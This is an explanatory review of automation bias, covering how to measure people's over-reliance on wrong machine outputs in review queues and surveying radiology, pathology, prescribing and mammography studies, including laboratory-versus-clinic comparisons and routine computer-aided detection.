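# Automation bias from the laboratory to live review queues: how large it is and how to measure it

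## What automation bias is and how its size is expressed

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Psychologists who studied airline cockpits described it in the 1990s. Researchers have since looked for it among physicians reading electrocardiograms, medical students prescribing drugs and pathologists examining tumour samples. It matters wherever an organisation relies on a person to catch a computer's mistakes.

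Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a doctor drops a safe medicine because the prescribing software raised a false alarm. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a harmful medicine because the software raised no alert.

Many definitions of automation bias describe a mental process. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, adopt one in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An organisation cannot observe vigilance directly, but it can count errors. For measurement, automation bias is the extra errors people make because a machine gave the wrong output or gave no output, compared with the errors the same people make on the same cases without the machine.

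People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with American military cadets and members of the public, found this failure, which it calls algorithm aversion, more common than automation bias in both groups. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People took the AI's advice only 34 percent of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

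Their estimates imply that the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The AI was right on 77 percent of cases, so people did better overall with it than without it. A system can therefore cause automation bias and still improve accuracy overall. The size of the bias measures only how much accuracy falls when the AI is wrong, so it can't by itself settle whether to use the system.

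### The review queue and the target quantity

In a review queue, a machine proposes a decision on each case (this payment is fraudulent, this scan is clear) and a person accepts or rejects it. The organisation then acts on the person's decision, often without anyone learning whether it was correct. Accepting an output closes the case and leaves the same log entry whether the output was right or wrong, so the override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers reject) is not enough on its own to detect automation bias.

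The quantity a deployer needs is a difference between two error rates:

$$\text{automation bias} = P(\text{error} \mid \text{wrong output shown}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{no output shown})$$

Both rates must come from the same cases, with the second serving as the unaided baseline. Comparing reviewers' errors on cases the machine got wrong with their errors on cases it got right doesn't require hiding outputs, but it can overstate the bias because machines and people often find the same cases hard. Suppose reviewers err on 20 percent of the cases the machine got wrong and on 5 percent of the rest, a difference of 15 points. If the same reviewers would have erred on 18 percent of the first group without the machine, the bias is 2 points and the other 13 points come from the difficulty of the cases.

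In an omission error, the machine's wrong output is the absence of a flag, so the reviewer's screen may look the same with or without the machine. The difference is whether the reviewer believes that something else has already checked the case.

### Three baselines

Published studies subtract different baselines when they calculate the size of automation bias. Some compare wrong advice with no advice, some with correct advice, and some with the same wrong advice attributed to a person.

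Lyell and colleagues included the first two baselines in their experiment, which shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for them. Students missed it in 49.1 percent of scenarios with no decision support, 8.3 percent when the software correctly flagged it, and 77.8 percent when the software failed to flag it.

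The wrong output added 28.7 points of error compared with no support and 69.5 compared with correct support. The larger figure includes the 40.8 points of benefit that working software would have brought, so it measures how much worse decisions get when the software fails. The smaller figure measures the harm to people who could otherwise have relied on their own judgment. In the same scenario, the faulty software also raised a false alarm about a safe medicine, which may have drawn attention away from the dangerous one and so increased even the smaller figure.

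Much-quoted figures from radiology use accuracy with correct advice as the baseline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 percent when it was wrong. That fall is not directly comparable with a difference from unaided reading.

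The remaining baseline presents the same wrong advice but attributes it to a person instead of a machine, to test whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants were predisposed to trust an automated aid over a human one. Finding no such preference would not rule out a serious problem for a deployer, because people may follow a colleague's bad advice just as readily. This comparison is most useful to an organisation choosing between a machine and a person as first reader.

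### One result on several scales

Even with the baseline settled, the same result can look large or small depending on how it is expressed. In an invented queue of 2,000 cases, the machine is wrong on 200. Reviewers make 20 errors on those 200 cases when the output is hidden, and 50 when they judge them again with the wrong output in view. On the second pass, they make errors on 36 of the 180 cases they first judged correctly and correct 6 of their original 20 errors.

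| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 50/200 − 20/200 | 15 points |
| Risk ratio | 25% ÷ 10% | 2.5 |
| Odds ratio | (50/150) ÷ (20/180) | 3.0 |
| Switched from correct to wrong, as a share of judgements correct at first | 36/180 | 20% |
| The same switches, as a share of cases with wrong output | 36/200 | 18% |
| The same switches, as a share of the whole queue | 36/2,000 | 1.8% |

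A vendor could report that wrong outputs caused errors in 1.8 percent of decisions, and a critic could report just as accurately that those outputs tripled the odds of an error.

Ratios also depend on the unaided error rate. If reviewers had erred on 60 percent of the 200 cases unaided and on 75 percent with the wrong output, the difference would still be 15 points, or 30 extra bad decisions, but the risk ratio would drop from 2.5 to 1.25 and the odds ratio from 3.0 to 2.0. For a single queue, the percentage-point difference is the most useful scale because multiplying it by the number of wrong outputs gives the number of extra errors. However, the unaided error rate limits how large the difference can be. If people already err on 90 percent of cases, their error rate can rise by at most 10 points.

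Goddard prefers the switching measure, under the name "negative consultations", and considers it the clearest sign of automation bias because it leaves out people who would have given the wrong answer anyway and so were not misled. Across four medical studies, the rate ranged from 6 to 11 percent of cases. Those studies had no control group, however, so some of the switches may reflect the normal variation in people's answers when they judge a case twice.

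The size of a reported rate also depends on its denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later. In 38 of 560 judgements, or 7 percent, wrong AI guidance led experts to abandon a correct first estimate. This could not happen when the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was wrong, but the 560 include those judgements. The rate among cases where the expert was first right and the AI was wrong must therefore be higher than 7 percent.

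### Sensitivity and criterion

Error rates on wrong outputs do not measure how reviewers handle correct ones. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every machine error but is useless, because they also reject every correct output. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, therefore measures both sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones, and the criterion, which is how readily the reviewer accepts outputs.

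*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people checking AI-assisted work. Let $H$ be the share of wrong outputs a reviewer rejects and $FA$ the share of right outputs the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

where $d'$ is sensitivity, $c$ is the criterion, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1). A $d'$ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell right from wrong outputs at all. A higher $c$ means the reviewer accepts more readily.

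Two reviewers who each catch 70 percent of wrong outputs have the same miss rate but can need different help. If one of them also rejects 5 percent of right outputs, that reviewer has a $d'$ of 2.17 and a $c$ of 0.56. This reviewer is good at the task and inclined to accept, so a nudge towards suspicion might be enough. If the other rejects 40 percent of right outputs, that reviewer has a $d'$ of 0.78 and a $c$ of −0.14, and is already suspicious but needs better evidence or training.

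Ready acceptance is not always a mistake. The same paper gives the threshold at which rejecting an output starts to pay:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}$$

Here $V_{CR}$ and $V_H$ are the values of accepting a right output and rejecting a wrong one, while $C_{FA}$ and $C_M$ are the costs of rejecting a right output and accepting a wrong one. If the machine is right 19 times in 20 and the stakes are equal, the evidence in a case must favour "wrong" by 19 to 1 before a rejection is worthwhile. If the stakes attached to wrong outputs are 19 times as high, evidence that favours neither answer is enough. On this account, over-reliance means using a criterion for accepting outputs that is too lenient for the stakes.

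If a reviewer catches 10 out of 10 errors, $H$ is 1 and the formula gives an infinite value. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, giving 10.5/11, or about 95 percent. The sign of $c$ depends on what counts as the signal. Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit, so a negative value in their paper means a tendency to accept advice, whereas here it means a tendency to reject it. Sensitivity is the same either way. Entering their pooled rates for disagreements into the formulas above gives a $d'$ of roughly 0.43 and a $c$ of roughly −0.63, which means people distinguished good advice from bad poorly and tended to reject both.

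Both numbers measure how people treat outputs they can see. Without an unaided baseline, they cannot show how many of the resulting errors the machine caused.

### Two early estimates

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, counted people's errors in a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and advised them what to do, and others worked without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates, half of them with the aid, tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

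Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. That is about 41% against 3%, a difference of 38 percentage points. The risk ratio is nearly 14, mostly because the unaided group missed almost nothing. Both groups faced the same events, so the comparison gives a proper estimate of omission errors.

The commission result is weaker because Skitka reported no unaided rate to subtract, reasoning that such errors are possible only when an aid exists. Students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, or about 65 percent. Lyell and colleagues did measure such a baseline. Their students left out a safe medicine 7.4 percent of the time with no alert on the screen and 64.3 percent of the time with a false alert, a difference of 56.9 percentage points.

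In the flight task, students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They were novices using an unfamiliar aid, so the 38 points are good evidence that the effect exists but a poor guide to its size among experienced staff.

In the other early estimate, which Goddard pooled from four studies, wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 44 percent). Three of the studies concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms, and two of those accounted for more than three quarters of the statistical weight. The fourth compared nurses' ability to spot errors in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders, which is quite different from a machine giving wrong advice.

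In total, participants erred in 231 of 427 judgements (54 percent) with the computer's output and in 172 of 407 (42 percent) without it, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The four studies rank differently by risk ratio than by percentage-point difference. Southern's 2009 study had the largest risk ratio, 1.57, and a difference of 14.7 points. Hillson's 1995 study had a risk ratio of only 1.24 but a difference of 17.1 points, because 70 percent of its unaided readings were wrong.

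The 26 percent figure should therefore be reported with its baseline. In a queue where unaided reviewers err on 5 percent of cases, a 26 percent increase would add 1.3 percentage points of error. Rosbach and colleagues still quote the figure in 2026, taking it from a later review.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite recent experiments as evidence that automation bias persists with AI tools, but they give no pooled estimate of its size. They write that its magnitude and persistence "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability". Their only reference for that sentence is a 2017 systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, which predates today's language models.

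## Reader studies with deliberately wrong AI advice in radiology

Many recent estimates of automation bias come from radiology, where researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to an archived scan with a known diagnosis and see what a radiologist does. The best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), produced the mammography figures quoted earlier. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer.

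The researchers set all the suggestions in advance and presented them as an AI's. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table combines the results with the group sizes and experience levels reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

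| Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

With only five people in the very experienced group, the 95 percent interval around their 45.5 percent runs from about 34 to 57.

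Dratsch and colleagues did not have anyone read the mammograms without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The falls therefore mix the harm of wrong advice with the help of right advice. They may also include a difference in difficulty, because each radiologist saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms. For the inexperienced group, the fall breaks down as

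$$79.7 - 19.8 = (79.7 - u_R) + (u_R - u_W) + (u_W - 19.8)$$

where $u_R$ is the score the group would have reached unaided on the mammograms with right suggestions, and $u_W$ is its unaided score on those with wrong ones. The first bracket is the help, the middle one is the difference in difficulty, and the last is automation bias. If these radiologists would have scored 60 percent unaided on both sets, the bias is 40.2 points. If they would have scored 40 percent, it is 20.2 points. The experiment can't tell us which is closer.

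The missing baseline also makes it harder to compare novices with experts. When the suggestions were right, radiologists with five months' experience scored within three points of colleagues with almost 11 years'. The novices are unlikely to read that well alone, so right advice probably helped them more than it helped the experts. If so, part of their larger drop in score under wrong advice came from losing that help, and experience protects readers against wrong advice less than the table suggests.

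### False alarms and missed cancers

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI tool and once without it as a baseline, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the AI for half the scans, so practice and memory did not consistently favour one condition. On 10 of the scans, the tool had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. The software made these mistakes itself, but the researchers selected the scans to include them.

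Three radiologists at each level of experience judged the 10 false findings, which gives 30 judgements per group.

| Radiologists | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with false AI finding | Fall, in points (95% interval) | Follow-up recommended, without AI and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 40 (15 to 59) | 10, 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 13 (−11 to 36) | 11, 12 |
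| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0 (−23 to 23) | 11, 9 |

The intervals come from Newcombe's method for the difference between two proportions, which treats the judgements as independent. Accounting for the same people judging the same scans twice would probably narrow the intervals, but accounting for each group having only three people and 10 scans would widen them. Either way, only the inexperienced group shows a clear effect. The result for the very experienced group is compatible with both no bias and a bias of about 20 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune.

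"Unremarkable" in this study meant the radiologist was certain there was no aneurysm. A radiologist who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" adds to the fall without making a diagnostic error. Follow-up recommendations are closer to a real harm, since they send a healthy person for another scan or an invasive examination of the arteries. Among inexperienced radiologists, these rose from 10 to 22 of 30, also a change of 40 percentage points.

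Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A deployer would see the same unnecessary scan whether the radiologist believed the false alarm or ordered the scan for legal reasons, but training people to recognise false alarms would do little about the legal worry.

With the AI, the inexperienced group also found 100 percent of the real aneurysms, up from 69 percent, or about 11 more detections across the three readers. But they also made the 12 extra follow-up recommendations on harmless findings. Which matters more depends on how common aneurysms are, and they are far rarer in ordinary practice than in this set of scans.

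Besides raising false alarms, an AI can fail to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment on this by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the tool, a 32-point increase in omission errors.

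On 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, however, the readers did better with the AI. They correctly cleared 39 percent of these cases, compared with 21 percent unaided. The AI may have made readers less willing to recall anyone, which would reduce both false alarms and detection of missed cancers. Low suspicion scores may also have reassured them, because the tool flagged anything that scored at least 10 out of 100 and showed the score beside each flag. On one healthy mammogram where the highest score was 35, the number of readers who marked a false finding fell from six to two.

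Eye tracking showed only small changes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, so it is hard to attribute the whole 32-point loss to less careful looking. Readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. They also always did the reading with AI second, so practice and changes in their habits may also have affected the results.

### Following advice partway

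People can also move their judgement towards advice without fully adopting it, which psychologists call anchoring. Pathology offers a good test because experts give estimates on a continuous scale. Rosbach and colleagues, who found the 7 percent rate of harmful switches reported earlier, used a real model that was accurate on only about half of the tissue images. They modelled each expert's final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's original estimate and the AI's. The expert's estimate received a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44.

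A partial shift like this can cause an error or leave the decision unchanged, depending on where the estimate starts. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Suppose an expert first estimates 20 percent and the AI estimates 40. Without the model's constant term, the weights give a final estimate of 28.6 percent, which crosses the threshold. If the expert estimates 60 and the AI 80, the result is 68.2, and the decision stays the same although the AI had the same influence.

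The AI's weight of 0.44 probably overstates its influence on the experts. The AI's estimates and the experts' second estimates both track the true percentage of tumour cells, so the AI could have a positive weight in the model even if the experts had ignored it. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the weight came from the AI's influence.

Experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had 10 seconds. But wrong AI estimates moved 38 correct judgements to the wrong side of the threshold, while right estimates corrected only 29 wrong ones. An organisation that monitored average error would have seen an improvement, even though these switches, on balance, worsened the decision that matters for the patient.

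A mammography experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan gives limited support for having readers record their own opinion before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps that highlighted the areas behind its rating. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one BI-RADS category. Radiologists who saw the AI's rating first followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent). When they gave their own rating first, they switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9 percent).

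The first figure, unlike the second, includes cases in which a radiologist would have chosen the same wrong category without AI, so the small gap between the two figures does not show that recording an opinion first protected radiologists from the wrong advice. Recording an opinion first would still help a deployer use the log to identify which errors people made after seeing the AI's output.

With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8 and 17.2 percent. The heatmaps may not explain the whole drop, because they came in the final phase, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time. The researchers had also altered the AI's ratings by hand. If they left the heatmaps as the model produced them, a heatmap might sometimes have contradicted its rating, a clue that a real AI error might not provide. The simulated system in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also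 had a heatmap, as images in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show, and its users still followed a great deal of wrong advice.

### Wrong opinions from a machine and from a colleague

Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and an AI could replace one of them. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with mammograms from 220 women. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw marks left by a first reader, who was randomly either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The marks looked the same, but for a random half of the mammograms the researchers told the second reader who or what had made them.

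Second readers overturned wrong AI opinions more readily than wrong human ones. After the researchers adjusted for whether the initial opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the initial opinion came from the AI as when it came from a human (95 percent confidence interval, 1.45 to 3.15). Second readers also corrected mistakes more often when they were told the source of the initial opinion (19.1 percent of all cases) than when they were not (13.6 percent).

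The experiment compared a machine with a person as the first reader and had no unaided arm, so this result does not rule out automation bias, even though it looks like the opposite. Second readers left 233 of 446 wrong initial opinions uncorrected, counting each breast separately. They would have made some of those mistakes alone, but the study did not measure how many.

Differences in the kind of mistake may explain much of the odds ratio. Second readers removed the AI's false marks in 63 percent of cases when the mark was on a large benign calcium deposit, in 46 percent when it was on tiny deposits and in only 21 percent when it was on a benign mass. Adjusting for whether an opinion was wrong does not account for how obvious the error was. If the AI's mistakes were easier to spot than a colleague's, radiologists would correct it more often even if they trusted both equally.

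Second readers also seemed generally willing to overrule the AI. They dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked and none that a human had. Their extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's many false alarms, and final decisions were correct 80.8 percent of the time after an AI first read and 85.0 percent after a human one.

### Design choices that change the result

Researchers who simulate an AI can decide where its errors fall. They can put a wrong suggestion on a mammogram that most radiologists would have read correctly, so accuracy can fall further than on the hard cases where real systems often fail. How readers are prepared also matters. Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues with five sample scans on which the AI was right, whereas Sossavi and colleagues gave second readers a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures.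 That difference alone is a reason to expect more deference to the AI in the first two experiments.

The Cologne and Milan experiments both gave wrong advice on 30 percent of cases, far more than a hospital would accept. That raises the total harm. If people follow 36 percent of wrong suggestions, a system that is wrong on 30 percent of cases misleads them 108 times per 1,000 cases, while one that is wrong on 2 percent misleads them about seven times. However, each wrong suggestion could be less likely to mislead people when errors are frequent, because they have more chances to grow suspicious. Yet the inexperienced radiologists in Cologne gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging, although it had been right on only 38 of 50 mammograms. A high error rate may do little to reduce trust when nobody tells people which suggestions were wrong.

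*Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the readings in Cologne had no clinical consequences. This could bias the result in either direction. People may take less care when no patient depends on them, which would inflate the effect. But they also have no reason to fear a lawsuit, which two radiologists in the aneurysm study said would make them follow up a doubtful flag, and this could shrink the effect. A direct comparison with the clinic is needed to show whether radiologists read differently in the laboratory.

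Conspicuous errors reduce automation bias, as the calcium deposits did in the double-reading study. The Milan researchers avoided them by moving each rating only one category, which kept the advice plausible. But with small errors, the result depends on the scoring rule. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, groups BI-RADS 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 because the paired categories have similar consequences for treatment. If wrong advice moves a radiologist's rating from 4 to 5, that is not an error under this rule, but it would be in a study that requires the exact category.

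## The same mammograms read in the clinic and in the laboratory

Two research groups compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and in an experiment, and their results seem to contradict each other. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that radiologists did better in the clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that they missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the experiment. Both groups tested whether an error rate from an experiment holds in live work, though neither set out to measure automation bias.

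Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists each reread some mammograms that they had already read in the clinic. In the experiment, these were mixed with a common set that none of the nine had seen before, and both sets contained more cancers than ordinary screening does. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions in the experiment to recall women for further tests with their original clinical decisions. The radiologists performed better in the clinic, by a margin that chance would produce less than 4 percent of the time, and they also differed less from one another there.

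Evans and colleagues instead added test cases to live work, much as airports plant images of weapons to test baggage screeners. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the worklist of a hospital's screening service, under fictitious names. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing that any case had been planted. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

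In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30 percent (95 percent interval, about 19 to 44). In the laboratory they missed 12 percent. They recalled 20 percent of the healthy women in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The seven are better evidence than the eight that the setting mattered, because a group of six is more likely than a single reader to include someone who spots a difficult cancer.

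### Prevalence and the shift of criterion

Half of the cases in the laboratory session had cancer, compared with about 1 percent in the clinic, where the rate would have been about 0.3 percent without the added cases. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they can look at each image for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues attribute it mainly to a shift of criterion, meaning that when targets are rare, people are less willing to call something ambiguous a target and quicker to stop searching.

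Some shift is reasonable. If the stakes stay the same, the threshold formula given earlier implies that the evidence needed to justify a recall is 99 times as strong at 1 percent prevalence as at 50 percent.

A Swedish experiment shows the same trade-off more starkly. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women, from routine screening between 2010 and 2013. Three radiologists reread them, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. As in the original screening, two people read each mammogram and discussed any that either found suspicious.

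The table shows sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$) for both experiments, calculated with the earlier formulas. Cancer is the signal, so a higher $c$ means radiologists were more reluctant to recall women.

| Experiment and setting | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |
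| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, laboratory without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, laboratory with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | 0.20 |

In both experiments, radiologists were more reluctant to recall women in the clinic. In the American one, the values of $c$ and $d'$ in the two settings imply that radiologists required evidence about twice as strong in the clinic, far less than a 99-fold change. Their $d'$ was also lower in the clinic, which a shift of criterion alone would not cause. That drop may be chance, because the clinic figures come from only 50 readings of cancers and 50 of healthy cases.

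The Swedish figures can support both conclusions, depending on whether performance is judged by cancers found or by the share of correct decisions. Without AI, the laboratory readers caught 75 more cancers than the original screeners but wrongly recalled 118 more healthy women, so a smaller share of their decisions was correct (74 percent, against 80 percent in the clinic).

The prevalence effect can't be the whole explanation, though. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in Gur's experiment also caught a larger share of cancers in the clinic, whereas the effect predicts a smaller share. Other differences between the settings must have outweighed it.

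### Information, case selection and stakes

One such difference is the information available to readers. According to Soh and colleagues, Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, only in the clinic. The laboratory readers in Sweden had no earlier mammograms and no information about biopsies or symptoms. Some of the apparent advantage of clinical reading may therefore come from having more information.

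To try to keep the information equal, Soh and colleagues had ten screening experts in Australia each reread up to 200 of their own past cases under test conditions. Agreement with the original decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 when experts reread the cases in their usual clinic and 0.73 in a laboratory, so the room made little difference. Without earlier mammograms for comparison, agreement was 0.69. When a separate group took the same test twice, agreement between the two sessions was 0.77, so much of the disagreement was ordinary variation in judgement.

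Overall accuracy was slightly higher on the tests than in the clinic, but the way the researchers chose cases could explain this. For each expert, they sought 10 cancers the expert had caught and 10 the expert had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at about half. Some of those misses would have been bad luck, so the experts could be expected to catch more on a second reading with the same skill and effort.

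The way cases are selected can also favour the clinic. When a radiologist recalls a woman with cancer, follow-up tests usually confirm the disease and put the case on record. If the radiologist misses the cancer, it may stay unknown for years. Comparisons that draw their cancer cases from past clinical work can therefore make the original readings look more accurate than they were. This may have happened in both Gur's experiment and the Swedish one.

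Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the cases before anyone had read them for the comparison. The cases included difficult cancers, some of which radiologists had overlooked at an earlier screening, so 30 percent is not the hospital's usual miss rate. The healthy cases may also have been hard. Radiologists in the clinic recalled 20 percent of them, about twice the usual rate in American community practice.

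Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, radiologists knew that they were in a study and that finding a cancer would not affect anyone's care. The researchers argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, so it is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. But people may be more careful when they know someone will check every answer, and Soh and colleagues list scrutiny by evaluators as something that can distort test results.

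The readers also differed, because the six who took part in the laboratory session had made only 41 percent of the clinical readings. In those readings alone, the pattern was the same but the evidence was weaker. A better-controlled experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if cancers made up even 10 percent of a live worklist, and a laboratory session with 50 cancers at 1 percent prevalence would need 4,950 healthy mammograms.

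Neither experiment isolates automation bias. In Gur's experiment, the software was only one of several differences between the clinic and the laboratory. Evans and colleagues used mammograms with computer-aided detection marks but did not compare readings with and without the marks. The 18-point rise in missed cancers is therefore a difference between settings, and we cannot attribute it to the software.

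The prevalence effect still matters to a deployer because wrong machine outputs are usually rare in live work. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of them than in experiments like the one by Dratsch and colleagues, where 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong. But reviewers also miss rare problems more often when they work without a machine. If rarity raises the unaided error rate and the error rate with wrong output by the same amount, automation bias stays the same even though reviewers miss more.

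Test results are an even weaker guide to how individuals perform in the clinic. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment by Rutter and Taplin in which 27 American radiologists read 113 test mammograms. Those who correctly cleared more healthy women on the test tended to do so in the clinic too, with a moderate correlation of 0.41. The researchers found no evidence of a similar link for the share of cancers caught. A deployer that uses a test to find reviewers who miss too much could easily pick the wrong people.

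### Computer-aided detection in routine use

Computer-aided detection is the clearest case of a machine aid that researchers studied first in the laboratory and then in routine use. American regulators approved it for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancers were found only after a negative screening. The radiologists identified cancer in 42.1 percent of readings with the software and 32.2 percent without it. They also recalled 23.9 percent of healthy women with the software, compared with 16.9 percent without it.

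The formulas above give a $d'$ of 0.49 for these results without the software and 0.51 with it. With the software, radiologists were more willing to recall women but hardly any better at telling which ones had cancer. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per case, so they had many reasons to look again at healthy tissue.

A later experiment by Taplin and colleagues, which Patient Care Online reports, found no overall benefit from the software. Nineteen radiologists read 341 mammograms. Of the cancers that appeared within a year, they caught 63.2 percent without the software and 62 percent with it. However, they were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. Omission errors would produce this pattern, but the unmarked lesions may simply have been harder to recognise, and there is no unaided baseline for them to check this against.

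Fenton and colleagues studied the software in routine use, with 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they found its use was associated with 32 percent more recalls and 20 percent more biopsies, without a clear improvement in the early detection of invasive cancer.

A larger comparison covered 323,973 women screened in American community practice from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with the software (95 percent interval, 83.6 to 86.9) and 87.3 percent without it (84.5 to 89.7). They correctly cleared 91.6 percent of healthy cases with it and 91.4 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of catching a cancer were 0.81 times as high with the software as without it, but the interval ran from 0.60 to 1.10, so the data are compatible with some harm, no effect or a small benefit.

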